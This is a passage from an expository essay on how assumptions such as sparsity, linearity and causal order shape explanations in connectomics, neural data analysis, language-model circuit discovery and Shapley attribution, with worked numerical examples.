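A functional connection can run through several intermediate neurons, so synapse counts alone do not predict it. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole wiring diagram, taking the strength of each connection from its synapse count and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but across all pairs the predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

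Wrong strengths or signs could have caused the poor agreement, so the team also fitted both to the measurements, allowing only the connections in the diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor. This fit tests the sparse diagram more directly, because only the strengths and signs of the listed connections could change.

Some of the missing connections do not use synapses. Neurons also release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that diffuse to cells some distance away. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts this kind of release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses agreed better with the wiring diagram.

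The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but non-connected in the mutants. Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because the search would miss pairs that communicate both through synapses and by diffusion.

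Diffusing chemicals explain only part of the mismatch, because agreement with the diagram was poor even in the mutants. The simulation's assumptions about timing may account for some of the rest. The worms were also immobilised, and came from an engineered strain that moves at a fifth of the usual speed or less even when free. Because the team activated neurons one at a time, the atlas cannot show effects that require two neurons to be active at once.

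The diffuse network could be far denser than the synaptic one. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, linked two neurons if one produces a neuropeptide, the other has a matching receptor, and the two are close enough for the neuropeptide to travel between them. Between 34% and 44% of all possible links met these conditions, depending on how far they assumed neuropeptides travel. At most about 5% of these links coincide with a chemical synapse. A pair of neurons called CAN, which have no chemical synapses, are well connected in the neuropeptide network.

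These are possible routes, inferred from gene expression and from tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors. Randi and colleagues measured responses over 30 seconds and found far fewer connections. The two results are compatible because neuropeptides often act more slowly than that. Still, the 34% is not a measure of working connections.

### The wiring diagram as a prior

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using a sparse wiring diagram in a more flexible way. The "effectome" is their name for a complete table of how strongly each neuron in the fly's brain directly affects each of the others. To estimate one entry, an experimenter stimulates neuron X with a laser that varies at random and calculates

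effect of X on Y = (covariance of the laser with Y one step later) / (covariance of the laser with X)

If a stronger pulse raises X by 2 units and Y by 1 unit a moment later, the estimated effect of X on Y is 0.5. A hidden neuron that drives both X and Y can bias Granger causality, but it does not bias this estimate, because the neuron's activity is unrelated to the laser.

Its weakness is that it needs a lot of data. The fly has more than 100,000 neurons, so there are about 10 billion possible effects of one neuron on another, but synapses join only about 0.01% of the pairs. Pospisil and colleagues give each effect a bell-shaped prior centred on a value proportional to the number of synapses. The variance is the magnitude of that value plus a small constant, so the prior for a pair without synapses is a narrow peak at zero. In simulations of the whole brain, the prior reduced the error at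 least tenfold for the same amount of data.

Data can overrule this prior, but very slowly. For a pair without synapses, the estimate is

measured effect × v / (v + 1/n)

where v is the prior variance, n is the number of samples, and each sample has an error of variance 1. Suppose v is 0.0001 and the neurons really do have an effect of 0.5 on one another that the diagram lacks. After 100 samples the estimate is 0.005, after 10,000 it is 0.25, and only after a million does it reach 0.495. The opposite mistake is much easier to correct. If the diagram lists a connection with a predicted strength of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.5, but the connection has no effect, 100 samples reduce the estimate to about 0.01.

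Without the small constant, v would be zero for unconnected pairs, which would rule out such an effect. Pospisil and colleagues confirmed in another simulation that their estimates approach the truth even when the prior is completely wrong. But in a real experiment of limited length, a connection missing from the diagram could be hard to distinguish from no connection. The tenfold gain also comes from simulations in which pairs without synapses had no direct effect on each other, so the prior was right about them by design.

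Two other choices are harder to correct with data. The model assumes that every influence acts after the same short delay, 1 millisecond in the simulations, so it cannot represent the slow effects of neuropeptides. Pospisil and colleagues suggest including longer delays to capture them. They also use the wiring diagram to decide which neurons to stimulate first, and choose the groups that should have the largest effect on the rest of the brain if the diagram is right. Researchers who follow this plan may never test a group whose influence depends on diffusing chemicals.

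The diagram contains a threshold like the lasso's. Pospisil and colleagues set connections of fewer than five synapses to zero because human proofreaders did not check them. A neuron with four synapses from each of 100 partners would lose all 400, while a connection of five synapses would be kept. The threshold also removes many false connections, and the estimates can in principle restore a real one that was removed.

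There are good reasons to trust the diagram for many purposes. Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may work especially well in an animal as small as a worm, so the fly could depend on it less. Pospisil and colleagues' ranking put a known motion-detecting circuit first. In their review *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) describe how researchers used wiring alone to predict that Dm3, a group of visual neurons in the fly, helps detect shapes, and later confirmed this with recordings. They also warn that wiring diagrams omit chemical modulation and changes in synaptic strength, among other things. A successful prediction about one circuit shows that its synapses matter, but not how much signaling occurs without synapses elsewhere.

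### When zeros remove an error

Neuroscientists often want to know how much of a neuron's activity comes from a stimulus (tuning) and how much comes from other recorded neurons (coupling). Earlier studies that estimated both together found coupling far more important. In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) argue that this result is partly an error and that knowing which connections are zero can remove the error.

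In a small example of the problem, two neurons each respond to a stimulus with strength 1 and receive the same hidden input with strength 1, but neither affects the other. The stimulus, the hidden input and each neuron's private noise are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The table gives three accounts of the first neuron, treating the second neuron's responses as known.

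| Account | Coupling to second neuron | Tuning to stimulus | Hidden input | Variance of private noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Coupling only | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All three accounts, and infinitely many others, imply the same averages, variances and correlations for everything the researcher can record. But if the researcher knows that the coupling is zero, only the true account remains. Sachdeva and colleagues prove more generally that, with the other neurons' responses fixed, the strengths are identifiable if the researcher knows which of them are zero, there are at least as many zeros as hidden inputs, and a further technical condition holds.

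The strengths assumed to be zero must actually be zero. A researcher who wrongly took the tuning to be zero would also get a unique answer, the "coupling only" account, which is wrong about everything except the noise. A general preference for few connections does not help choose between the accounts here, because each has exactly two non-zero strengths. In larger recordings, the true pattern often has many more zeros than the theorem requires, which makes a wrong pattern less likely to fit equally well.

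Repeated fits can agree even when many answers fit the data equally well, so their agreement is no evidence that an answer is identifiable. Sachdeva and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to simulated data from 30 different starting points, and the results were nearly identical, all with too much coupling and too little tuning. In a further test with widely spaced starting points, the fits gathered where the private noise was greatest, which is the mixed account in the table.

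In further simulations, the error almost disappeared when the researchers supplied the true pattern of zeros and allowed for hidden inputs. When they estimated the pattern in a separate first step, some error remained, but much less than with the usual model, which has no hidden inputs. Allowing for hidden inputs without selecting connections left the error about as large as before, and so did adding a lasso-style penalty, which favors small weights, while fitting the connection strengths.

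Sachdeva and colleagues consider a false zero more harmful than a false connection, because omitting a real influence distorts the estimates of the others. This is a reason to avoid high thresholds, even when using sparsity as a remedy. Their model can also represent some diffuse influences, since a chemical signal that reaches many neurons can count as a hidden input. A hundred weak connections from recorded neurons would still be at risk of being set to zero.

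The results from real brains are less uniform. In recordings from monkey visual cortex and rat auditory cortex, the new method gave more weight to tuning, though coupling remained the largest influence. Individual coupling strengths also rose, which the simulations had not predicted. In a second visual data set, tuning hardly changed and coupling fell. In recordings from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, neither changed much. The balance moved towards tuning in all three cortical data sets, as expected if the usual method overstates coupling. But nobody knows the true strengths in these brains, so the evidence for an error comes mainly from the proof and the simulations.

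### One small circuit per task

Researchers who study language models often look for a single small circuit behind each task. They collect examples, estimate how much each connection matters to each one, and average these scores over the examples. They keep the highest-ranked connections, usually enough for the circuit alone to reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour. This method assumes that few connections matter and that every example uses the same ones. A connection that matters in only 5% of the examples, with an effect of 1 in each, has an average score of 0.05, so it ranks below a connection with an effect of 0.1 in every example.

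Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the second assumption by mixing an addition task with a task that required remembering which object a text had placed in which box. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every connection ablated. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's connections.

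| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's examples, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Nearly all of its connections (98%) also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task would have found a small circuit with good scores and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

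Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens within ordinary tasks. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a circuit for each version. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, 43 had circuits that worked on each other's examples. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other version's examples, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first of several objects scored 0.93 on its own examples but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

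As a remedy, they group the examples by which connections matter to each one, then look for a circuit in each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other version, the grouping largely separated the two versions without using version labels. In four of those seven pairs, the circuits found in the groups clearly specialised. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method seems to detect only the largest differences.

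Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of variation. In their main task, a model had to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, and they varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, with three extractions for each frequency range and for a control set.

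Circuits from the same frequency range shared slightly more connections than circuits from different ranges, which made them look specialised. But connections found in only one range improved performance on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on that range. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between ranges also gave no reliable evidence that the model computed them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

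They checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same tests then correctly detected two mechanisms. This makes the negative result on copying much stronger, although the tests could still miss small effects or differences within a single component.

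The two papers conflict over what a difference between circuits means. Rai and colleagues treat low overlap between circuits as supporting evidence for separate mechanisms. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, and its median was 0.45 for the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other version. In the three largest models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, repeated extractions from the same frequency range overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.48. The methods and models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an overlap of 0.45 is by itself weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

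The two groups also interpret one-way success differently. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues count one-way success as a sign of diversity, but allow that one mechanism may include the other. Size is less likely to explain their results because they compared circuits of equal size.

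A third disagreement is about method. Rai and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients instead of removing each one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by removing connections one by one recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG does not fail everywhere, since Rai and colleagues' circuits often scored well on their own examples. But an incomplete circuit could fail on a new version of a task even if the model still used the same mechanism.

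The papers' results agree where their tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues also studied a copying task, and all nine pairs of versions had circuits that worked in both directions. A model may well copy rare and common words in the same way but use different mechanisms to recall the first and the eighth object in a list. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Swapping internal activity between the two versions in each pair, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between frequency ranges, would test whether the mechanisms are separate without depending on which connections a circuit happened to include.

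## What is lost when assumptions are dropped

Structural assumptions can hide mechanisms, but weaker assumptions allow more explanations to qualify. Researchers who relaxed their assumptions have found tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network and produced a test on which untrained networks score perfectly.

### Why a single answer always assumes something

The case for assumptions rests on three premises:

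1. Any set of data fits more than one mechanism.
2. Choosing one of these mechanisms therefore takes something that the data do not supply.
3. An explainer that returns a single mechanism has made such a choice.

It follows that every explainer that returns one answer assumes something beyond its data.

The weather figures fitted three causal graphs, and whether a treatment is worth giving can depend on which of several such graphs is correct. Suppose hospital records show that 80% of patients who took a drug had low blood pressure, compared with 20% of those who did not. Whether or not they took the drug, 90% of patients with low pressure recovered, and so did 50% of the others. Overall, 82% of the treated patients recovered and 58% of the untreated ones. Two explanations fit these records exactly. The drug may lower blood pressure, in which case it raises the chance of recovery by 24 percentage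 points, or doctors may have given it mainly to patients whose pressure was already low, in which case it has no effect on recovery.

The slogan "no causes in, no causes out" comes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). She starts with a rule for inferring causes from probabilities, under which C causes E if C makes E more probable in every group of cases that are alike in all the other causes of E. We can apply this rule only if we already know what those other causes are.

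Even that knowledge is not enough, as *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* illustrates with a telephone example. A friend dials, the phone rings and someone answers. When the phone rings, the friend's dialling makes no further difference to whether anyone answers, so comparing only those occasions would hide a real cause. Ignoring the ringing can also mislead, because if another caller always gets through first, the friend's dialling may still be correlated with an answer it never causes. Cartwright's solution is to group the occasions by whether the phone would have rung without the friend's call, which requires the investigator to know what made it ring in each case.

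The causal assumptions that go into a method can be general principles instead of particular facts. The PC algorithm doesn't need any causal arrows specified in advance, but it relies on the causal Markov condition and on faithfulness. An assumption in one study can also be a finding in another. If the hospital gave the drug to patients at random, the results would show whether it works, but not whether it works by lowering blood pressure.

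### Factors that no amount of data can separate

The same problem affects programs that learn to describe pictures. Researchers often assume that a few independent factors, such as the size and brightness of an object, produce each picture. They want a "disentangled" description, in which changing one factor changes only one number. Many methods try to learn such descriptions without supervision (from pictures with no labels for the factors).

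Suppose size and brightness are independent and each has a normal distribution with variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

m₁ = (size + brightness)/√2

m₂ = (size − brightness)/√2

The mixtures m₁ and m₂ are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A process that varies size and brightness separately therefore produces the same collection of pictures as one that varies m₁ and m₂ separately. A method that recovers size and brightness is right only if the first process made the pictures, and no one can tell from the pictures which process did.

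*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a much more general version. Any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, without changing the distribution of pictures. Finding the true factors therefore requires an assumption about the model, to pick out one set of factors, and an assumption about the data, to ensure that set is the true one.

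The right assumption can make the answer unique. Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their values fill a square, and only linear mixing is possible. Turning the square by 45° gives a diamond, in which a very large value of m₁ forces m₂ to be close to zero. The mixtures are no longer independent, so a search for independent factors can rule them out. Linear independent component analysis, an established method for separating mixed signals, works on this principle. It fails for normal distributions, as the earlier example shows. If curved mixing is possible, the theorem applies to evenly spread factors too. Sparse autoencoders also combine a linear decoder with an assumption about how the factors are distributed, namely that they are sparse.

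Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random starting points per setting. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the rest. Settings that had worked best on one set of images matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another set only 59% of the time. The researchers could recognise good models by using labels, but found no reliable way to do so without them.

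Unsupervised learning may still work despite the theorem, because real images may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, points out that the measures of success do not always agree on what counts as disentangled, so scoring also involves a choice.

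### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can see every part of an artificial network and run any experiment they like on it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether this access avoids the problem, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

Their main example was a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They listed every possible circuit and ran each as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of the 85, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

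They also tried the opposite approach, which starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". To check for an algorithm, researchers use an interchange test. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activity with activity from a run on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

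For example, the formula "a or b, but not both" has an intermediate step that computes a OR b. With the input (1, 0), this step and the whole formula both give 1. With (0, 0), the step gives 0. If certain neurons represent this step, copying their activity from the (0, 0) run into the (1, 0) run should change the network's output from 1 to 0. A perfect match passes every such test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

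Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first approach, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

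The 45,543 explanations are not all different algorithms, because two explanations count as rivals even if they propose the same algorithm in different neurons. But the search left out readings in which several neurons together represent one gate. Some of the 85 circuits would also probably fail a stricter test, which damages the circuit and the whole network in the same way to distinguish a complete account of an OR from an incomplete one.

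Preferring small circuits still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different postulates but make identical predictions. This reply works well for prediction, but rival circuits can imply different ways to control the network. An engineer who disables one circuit to stop a behaviour may find that another circuit still produces it.

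### Matching any algorithm to any network

Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability as exact causal discovery on a network's own computations, but researchers still have to group the many small steps into larger variables. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activity can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. The interchange test checks for this match, and its result depends on which maps the researcher allows.

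One common procedure first translates a layer's activity into new coordinates. It swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable for their values from another input, then translates the result back into ordinary activity. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the translation can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

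- The possible inputs form a list, as texts do, though the list may be infinite.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, each pattern of activity identifies its input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input from the activity, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map can produce a pattern of activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires, because the third condition guarantees that such a pattern exists. Since the map calculates the variable, the test succeeds even if the network never did.

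A similar problem arises with probes, which are small programs that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activity. Suppose a layer stores two input bits, a and b, in two neurons. A flexible probe can read both and compute their XOR itself, so it will seem to find XOR in a layer that has not computed it. A linear probe can't do this, because it only checks whether a weighted sum of the neurons' values exceeds a threshold, and no weighted sum separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a linear probe does find XOR in a layer, the network must already have done part of the computation.

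Sutter and colleagues tested their result on the task that the name-mover heads perform. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to predict who receives it. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Copying this variable from a sentence in which the giver was named first should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

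With flexible maps, untrained language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters passed the test perfectly. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth condition. With linear maps, the largest model's scores rose roughly in line with its ability and came close to perfect only after full training.

In another task, a small network judged whether two pairs of inputs either both matched or both differed. With linear maps, the intermediate steps were much easier to find in the first two layers than in the third, which seemed to show where the network performed them. With flexible maps, the difference disappeared because the steps could be found almost perfectly in every layer.

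The linearity assumption thus makes the test informative. A linear map fails on an untrained language model, so success on a trained one is some evidence that the model represents the variable. Success with a very flexible map is hardly any evidence, because such a map would probably succeed even if the model lacked the mechanism.

Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, so assuming linearity could cause a method to miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may perform part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the concepts are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though there is no agreed way to weigh the two.

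Testing the map on new cases may offer an alternative. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it did poorly. Such a test exposes a map that has only memorised its examples. But it relies on the network treating all names the same way, so a mechanism that works only for some names would also fail.

### Credit for a variable unrelated to the target

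Assumptions matter just as much to methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Suppose

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

y = signal

where signal and noise are independent, normally distributed and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This is Haufe and colleagues' earlier example in a slightly different form: the best predictor of y, x₁ − x₂, uses x₂ to remove the noise from x₁, although x₂ is unrelated to y. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor.

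An input's Shapley value is the average change in the best prediction when that input becomes known, taken over all orders in which the inputs can become known. If the signal is 2 and the noise is −1, then x₁ is 1, x₂ is −1 and y is 2. The best prediction is 0 when neither input is known. Knowing only x₁ raises it to 0.5, because on average half of x₁ is signal. Knowing only x₂ leaves it at 0, and knowing both raises it to 2.

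| Order | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ first | 2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.25 | 0.75 |

So x₂ receives more than a third of the credit, which fairly describes the predictor but not how x₂ relates to y.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise blood glucose. In their simulated data, Shapley values suggest that eating more carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely. As with the blocked drain and the flooded road, a large breakfast is another possible explanation for a high reading. In their equations, a glucose reading of 135 implies a 91% chance of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 50, but only 28% if it was 70. These probabilities are correct, but it is a mistake to read them as the effect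 of breakfast on diabetes.

### Using causal knowledge to correct the credit

Two methods correct this by using knowledge of how the variables affect one another. Ordinary Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, one of which, symmetry, requires equal credit for inputs that carry the same information. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) drops symmetry. The main version of the method averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the example, the noise measured by x₂ is a cause of x₁, so x₂ must come first. As a result, x₂ gets no credit and x₁ gets the full 2.

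Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, keeps every order but changes how it treats the inputs that are already known. Instead of observing their values, it asks what would happen if someone set them by intervention. The contribution of input xⱼ, given a set S of other inputs, is

E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

where E stands for the average value of y and do(S) means that someone has fixed the inputs in S from outside. If someone sets x₁ to 1 by hand, x₁ no longer contains any signal. Learning that x₂ is −1 then reveals nothing about y, so x₂ gets no credit in either order. When x₁ comes second, someone has set x₂ to −1. This lowers x₁ in a known way, and x₁ still reveals the signal. Its contributions are therefore 0.5 and 2, as before, and their average is 1.25.

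The total credit is now 1.25, although the prediction is 2. Martin and Haufe accept this loss because it follows from treating the input under study differently from the others. They also criticise the asymmetric method, in a version they adapted to explain data instead of a program. If a disease causes inflammation and inflammation causes fever, that version evaluates inflammation first and gives fever no credit, although fever is a sign of the disease. In cc-Shapley, fever gets some credit because one of its contributions is calculated from fever alone.

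Both methods can go wrong if the causal assumptions are wrong. With the asymmetric method, an analyst who wrongly believes that x₁ causes x₂ will use only the order with x₁ first. This gives x₂ a credit of 1.5, twice its ordinary Shapley value, so a false causal assumption does more harm here than no assumption. With cc-Shapley, an analyst who wrongly believes that both inputs cause y gets the ordinary Shapley values, including 0.75 for x₂.

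| Method | Causal belief | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | None | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | x₂ causes x₁ (correct) | 2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | x₁ causes x₂ (wrong) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| cc-Shapley | x₂ and y cause x₁ (correct) | 1.25 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | x₁ and x₂ cause y (wrong) | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The data do contain a clue to the last mistake. If x₂ caused both x₁ and y, and x₁ also caused y, then raising x₂ by 1 would raise y by 1 through x₁ and lower it by 1 directly. The two effects would have to cancel exactly, because x₂ and y are uncorrelated. Assuming faithfulness rules out this cancellation, but without that assumption there is no reason to prefer the true graph, since both graphs fit the data.

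The cc-Shapley method requires the whole causal graph, whereas the asymmetric method can use whatever part of the causal order is known and average over the rest. An algorithm can sometimes supply the graph. Martin and Haufe tested one that assumes linear effects and non-normal noise on 3,000 simulated systems, and the correction worked as intended, but the systems were designed to satisfy both assumptions.

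### Choosing among assumptions

The need to assume something does not justify any particular assumption. A sparsity prior, a linear map and a mistaken belief that x₁ causes x₂ all narrow the range of answers, and the mistaken belief does so as effectively as the correct one. Defenders of sparsity therefore cannot support it just by pointing out that everyone has to assume something.

A better defence is for researchers to state their assumptions and compare them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), takes this approach. It treats the field's central ideas, including superposition and the idea that networks represent concepts linearly, as hypotheses, and compares six research programmes by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. This makes it easier to see whether two groups disagree about a network or only about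 what to assume.

Leaving out an assumption can also bias an explanation. Ordinary Shapley values treat all orders alike, and in the example this equal treatment gives credit to the noise. An analyst who is unsure of the causal order can calculate the scores for each plausible order and report the range. For x₂, the range is 0 to 1.5, so any conclusion about it depends on the order.

Frye and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a program that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score, but imposing this order gave it the largest score of any input, even though the program was the same. The new score for sex also includes credit for the information it carries about later circumstances, such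 as occupation and hours of work, while the ordinary score divides that credit among all of these inputs. Which score is appropriate depends on the question, and comparing the two shows how much the ranking depends on the assumed order.

A comparison can show that an assumption matters without showing whether it is right. To judge that, researchers need further information, such as the labels Locatello and colleagues used to recognise their good models. Untrained language models served a similar purpose for Sutter and colleagues. Because those models had not learned the task, a map that found the algorithm in them was clearly too flexible. This is a reason to prefer linear maps for that task, though it doesn't prove that the trained model's representation is linear.

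## Testing whether an assumption hides a mechanism

Researchers can use four tests to choose between assumptions. They can predict the effect of an intervention that the analysis did not use, plant a known mechanism and check whether the explainer finds it, run the explainer on a system that lacks the mechanism, or run explainers with opposed assumptions on the same system.

### Predicting an intervention

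An account of how brain cells influence one another should predict what happens when someone stimulates a few of them. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) tested this in two monkeys in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*. They used a 4 by 4 millimetre grid of 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, with each electrode recording a small cluster of neurons. The researchers recorded activity while the monkeys sat awake in the dark and used it to estimate how strongly each cluster influences the others. They then stimulated one electrode at a time with weak pulses lasting 120 milliseconds, and compared the spikes at the other electrodes in the 200 milliseconds before and after.

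Their main method was convergent cross-mapping, which assumes that a system follows fixed rules with little randomness. If X influences Y in such a system, the history of Y contains traces of X. Suppose each new value of Y is some function f of its last value plus a tenth of the last value of X. Then

Xₜ = 10 × (Yₜ₊₁ − f(Yₜ))

so two successive values of Y are enough to work out X. Cross-mapping does this without knowing f:

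1. It describes each moment by the last few values of Y.
2. It searches the record for other moments when Y had a similar recent history.
3. It estimates X from the values that X had at those moments.
4. It scores the influence of X on Y by the correlation between the estimates and the true values of X.

Granger causality works in the opposite direction, using the past of X to predict Y.

Cross-mapping can also be wrong. In the earlier example, where x repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 and y copies it one step later, Granger causality finds no link. Cross-mapping finds the real influence of x on y, because recent values of y show which point the cycle has reached and therefore what x is. But recent values of x reveal y equally well, so cross-mapping also reports an influence of y on x that does not exist.

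In the monkeys, cross-mapping made useful predictions. Clusters with a significant estimated link from the stimulated site responded more strongly than the others. Both the estimated links and the responses weakened with distance, so a map of the electrodes would have predicted some of the responses without any causal analysis. But the difference between the clusters remained after the researchers removed the effect of distance.

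Nejatbakhsh and colleagues made the same comparison with four versions of Granger causality and with transfer entropy. None of these scored the affected pairs higher than the unaffected ones in both monkeys, although the simplest version of Granger causality reproduced the decline with distance. In a simulated network, cross-mapping scores at rest correlated with the effects of stimulation at 0.50 and the simplest Granger scores at 0.32, which correspond to about 25% and 10% of the variation. Transfer entropy had no significant positive correlation with the effects. The simulation probably favoured cross-mapping because the basic network followed deterministic rules, but this objection does not apply to the monkey results.

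This kind of test protects well against hidden common causes. If two clusters were active together only because both received the same input, stimulating one would not affect the other.

However, a correct prediction does not establish the wiring. The effect of a pulse may pass through several intermediate neurons, and the current may also excite nerve fibres that run past the electrode. The estimates and the stimulation also each dealt with one source at a time, so neither could reveal a cluster that responds only when two others are active together. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only pairwise effects and propose extending it to predict the effects of stimulating several electrodes at once.

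### Choosing what to disturb

An intervention can also miss a mechanism by disturbing the wrong part of the system. Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, calculate which disturbances are most informative in a linear model, where the next state of the brain is a weighted sum of its current activity plus outside input and noise. With a long recording, the error in the estimated weights is approximately

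error ≈ (total noise variance / T) × (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μₙ)

where T is the number of measurements and each μ is the variance of one independent pattern of activity across the recorded sites.

The patterns that vary least contribute most of the error. Suppose two patterns have variances of 1 and 0.01, so the sum in brackets is 1 + 100 = 101. Stimulation that doubles the stronger pattern's variance lowers the sum only to 100.5, while raising the weaker pattern's variance to 1 lowers it to 2.

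Ogino and colleagues simulated a system with a lasting rhythm of 10 cycles per second and another of 40 that quickly died away. An analysis of the undisturbed system misestimated the connections behind the faster rhythm because the recording contained so little of that rhythm. A single pulse revived it and made the estimates more accurate. In a system with rhythms of 10 and 20 cycles per second, stimulating at both frequencies worked better than stimulating at either one alone or spreading the same energy evenly over all frequencies.

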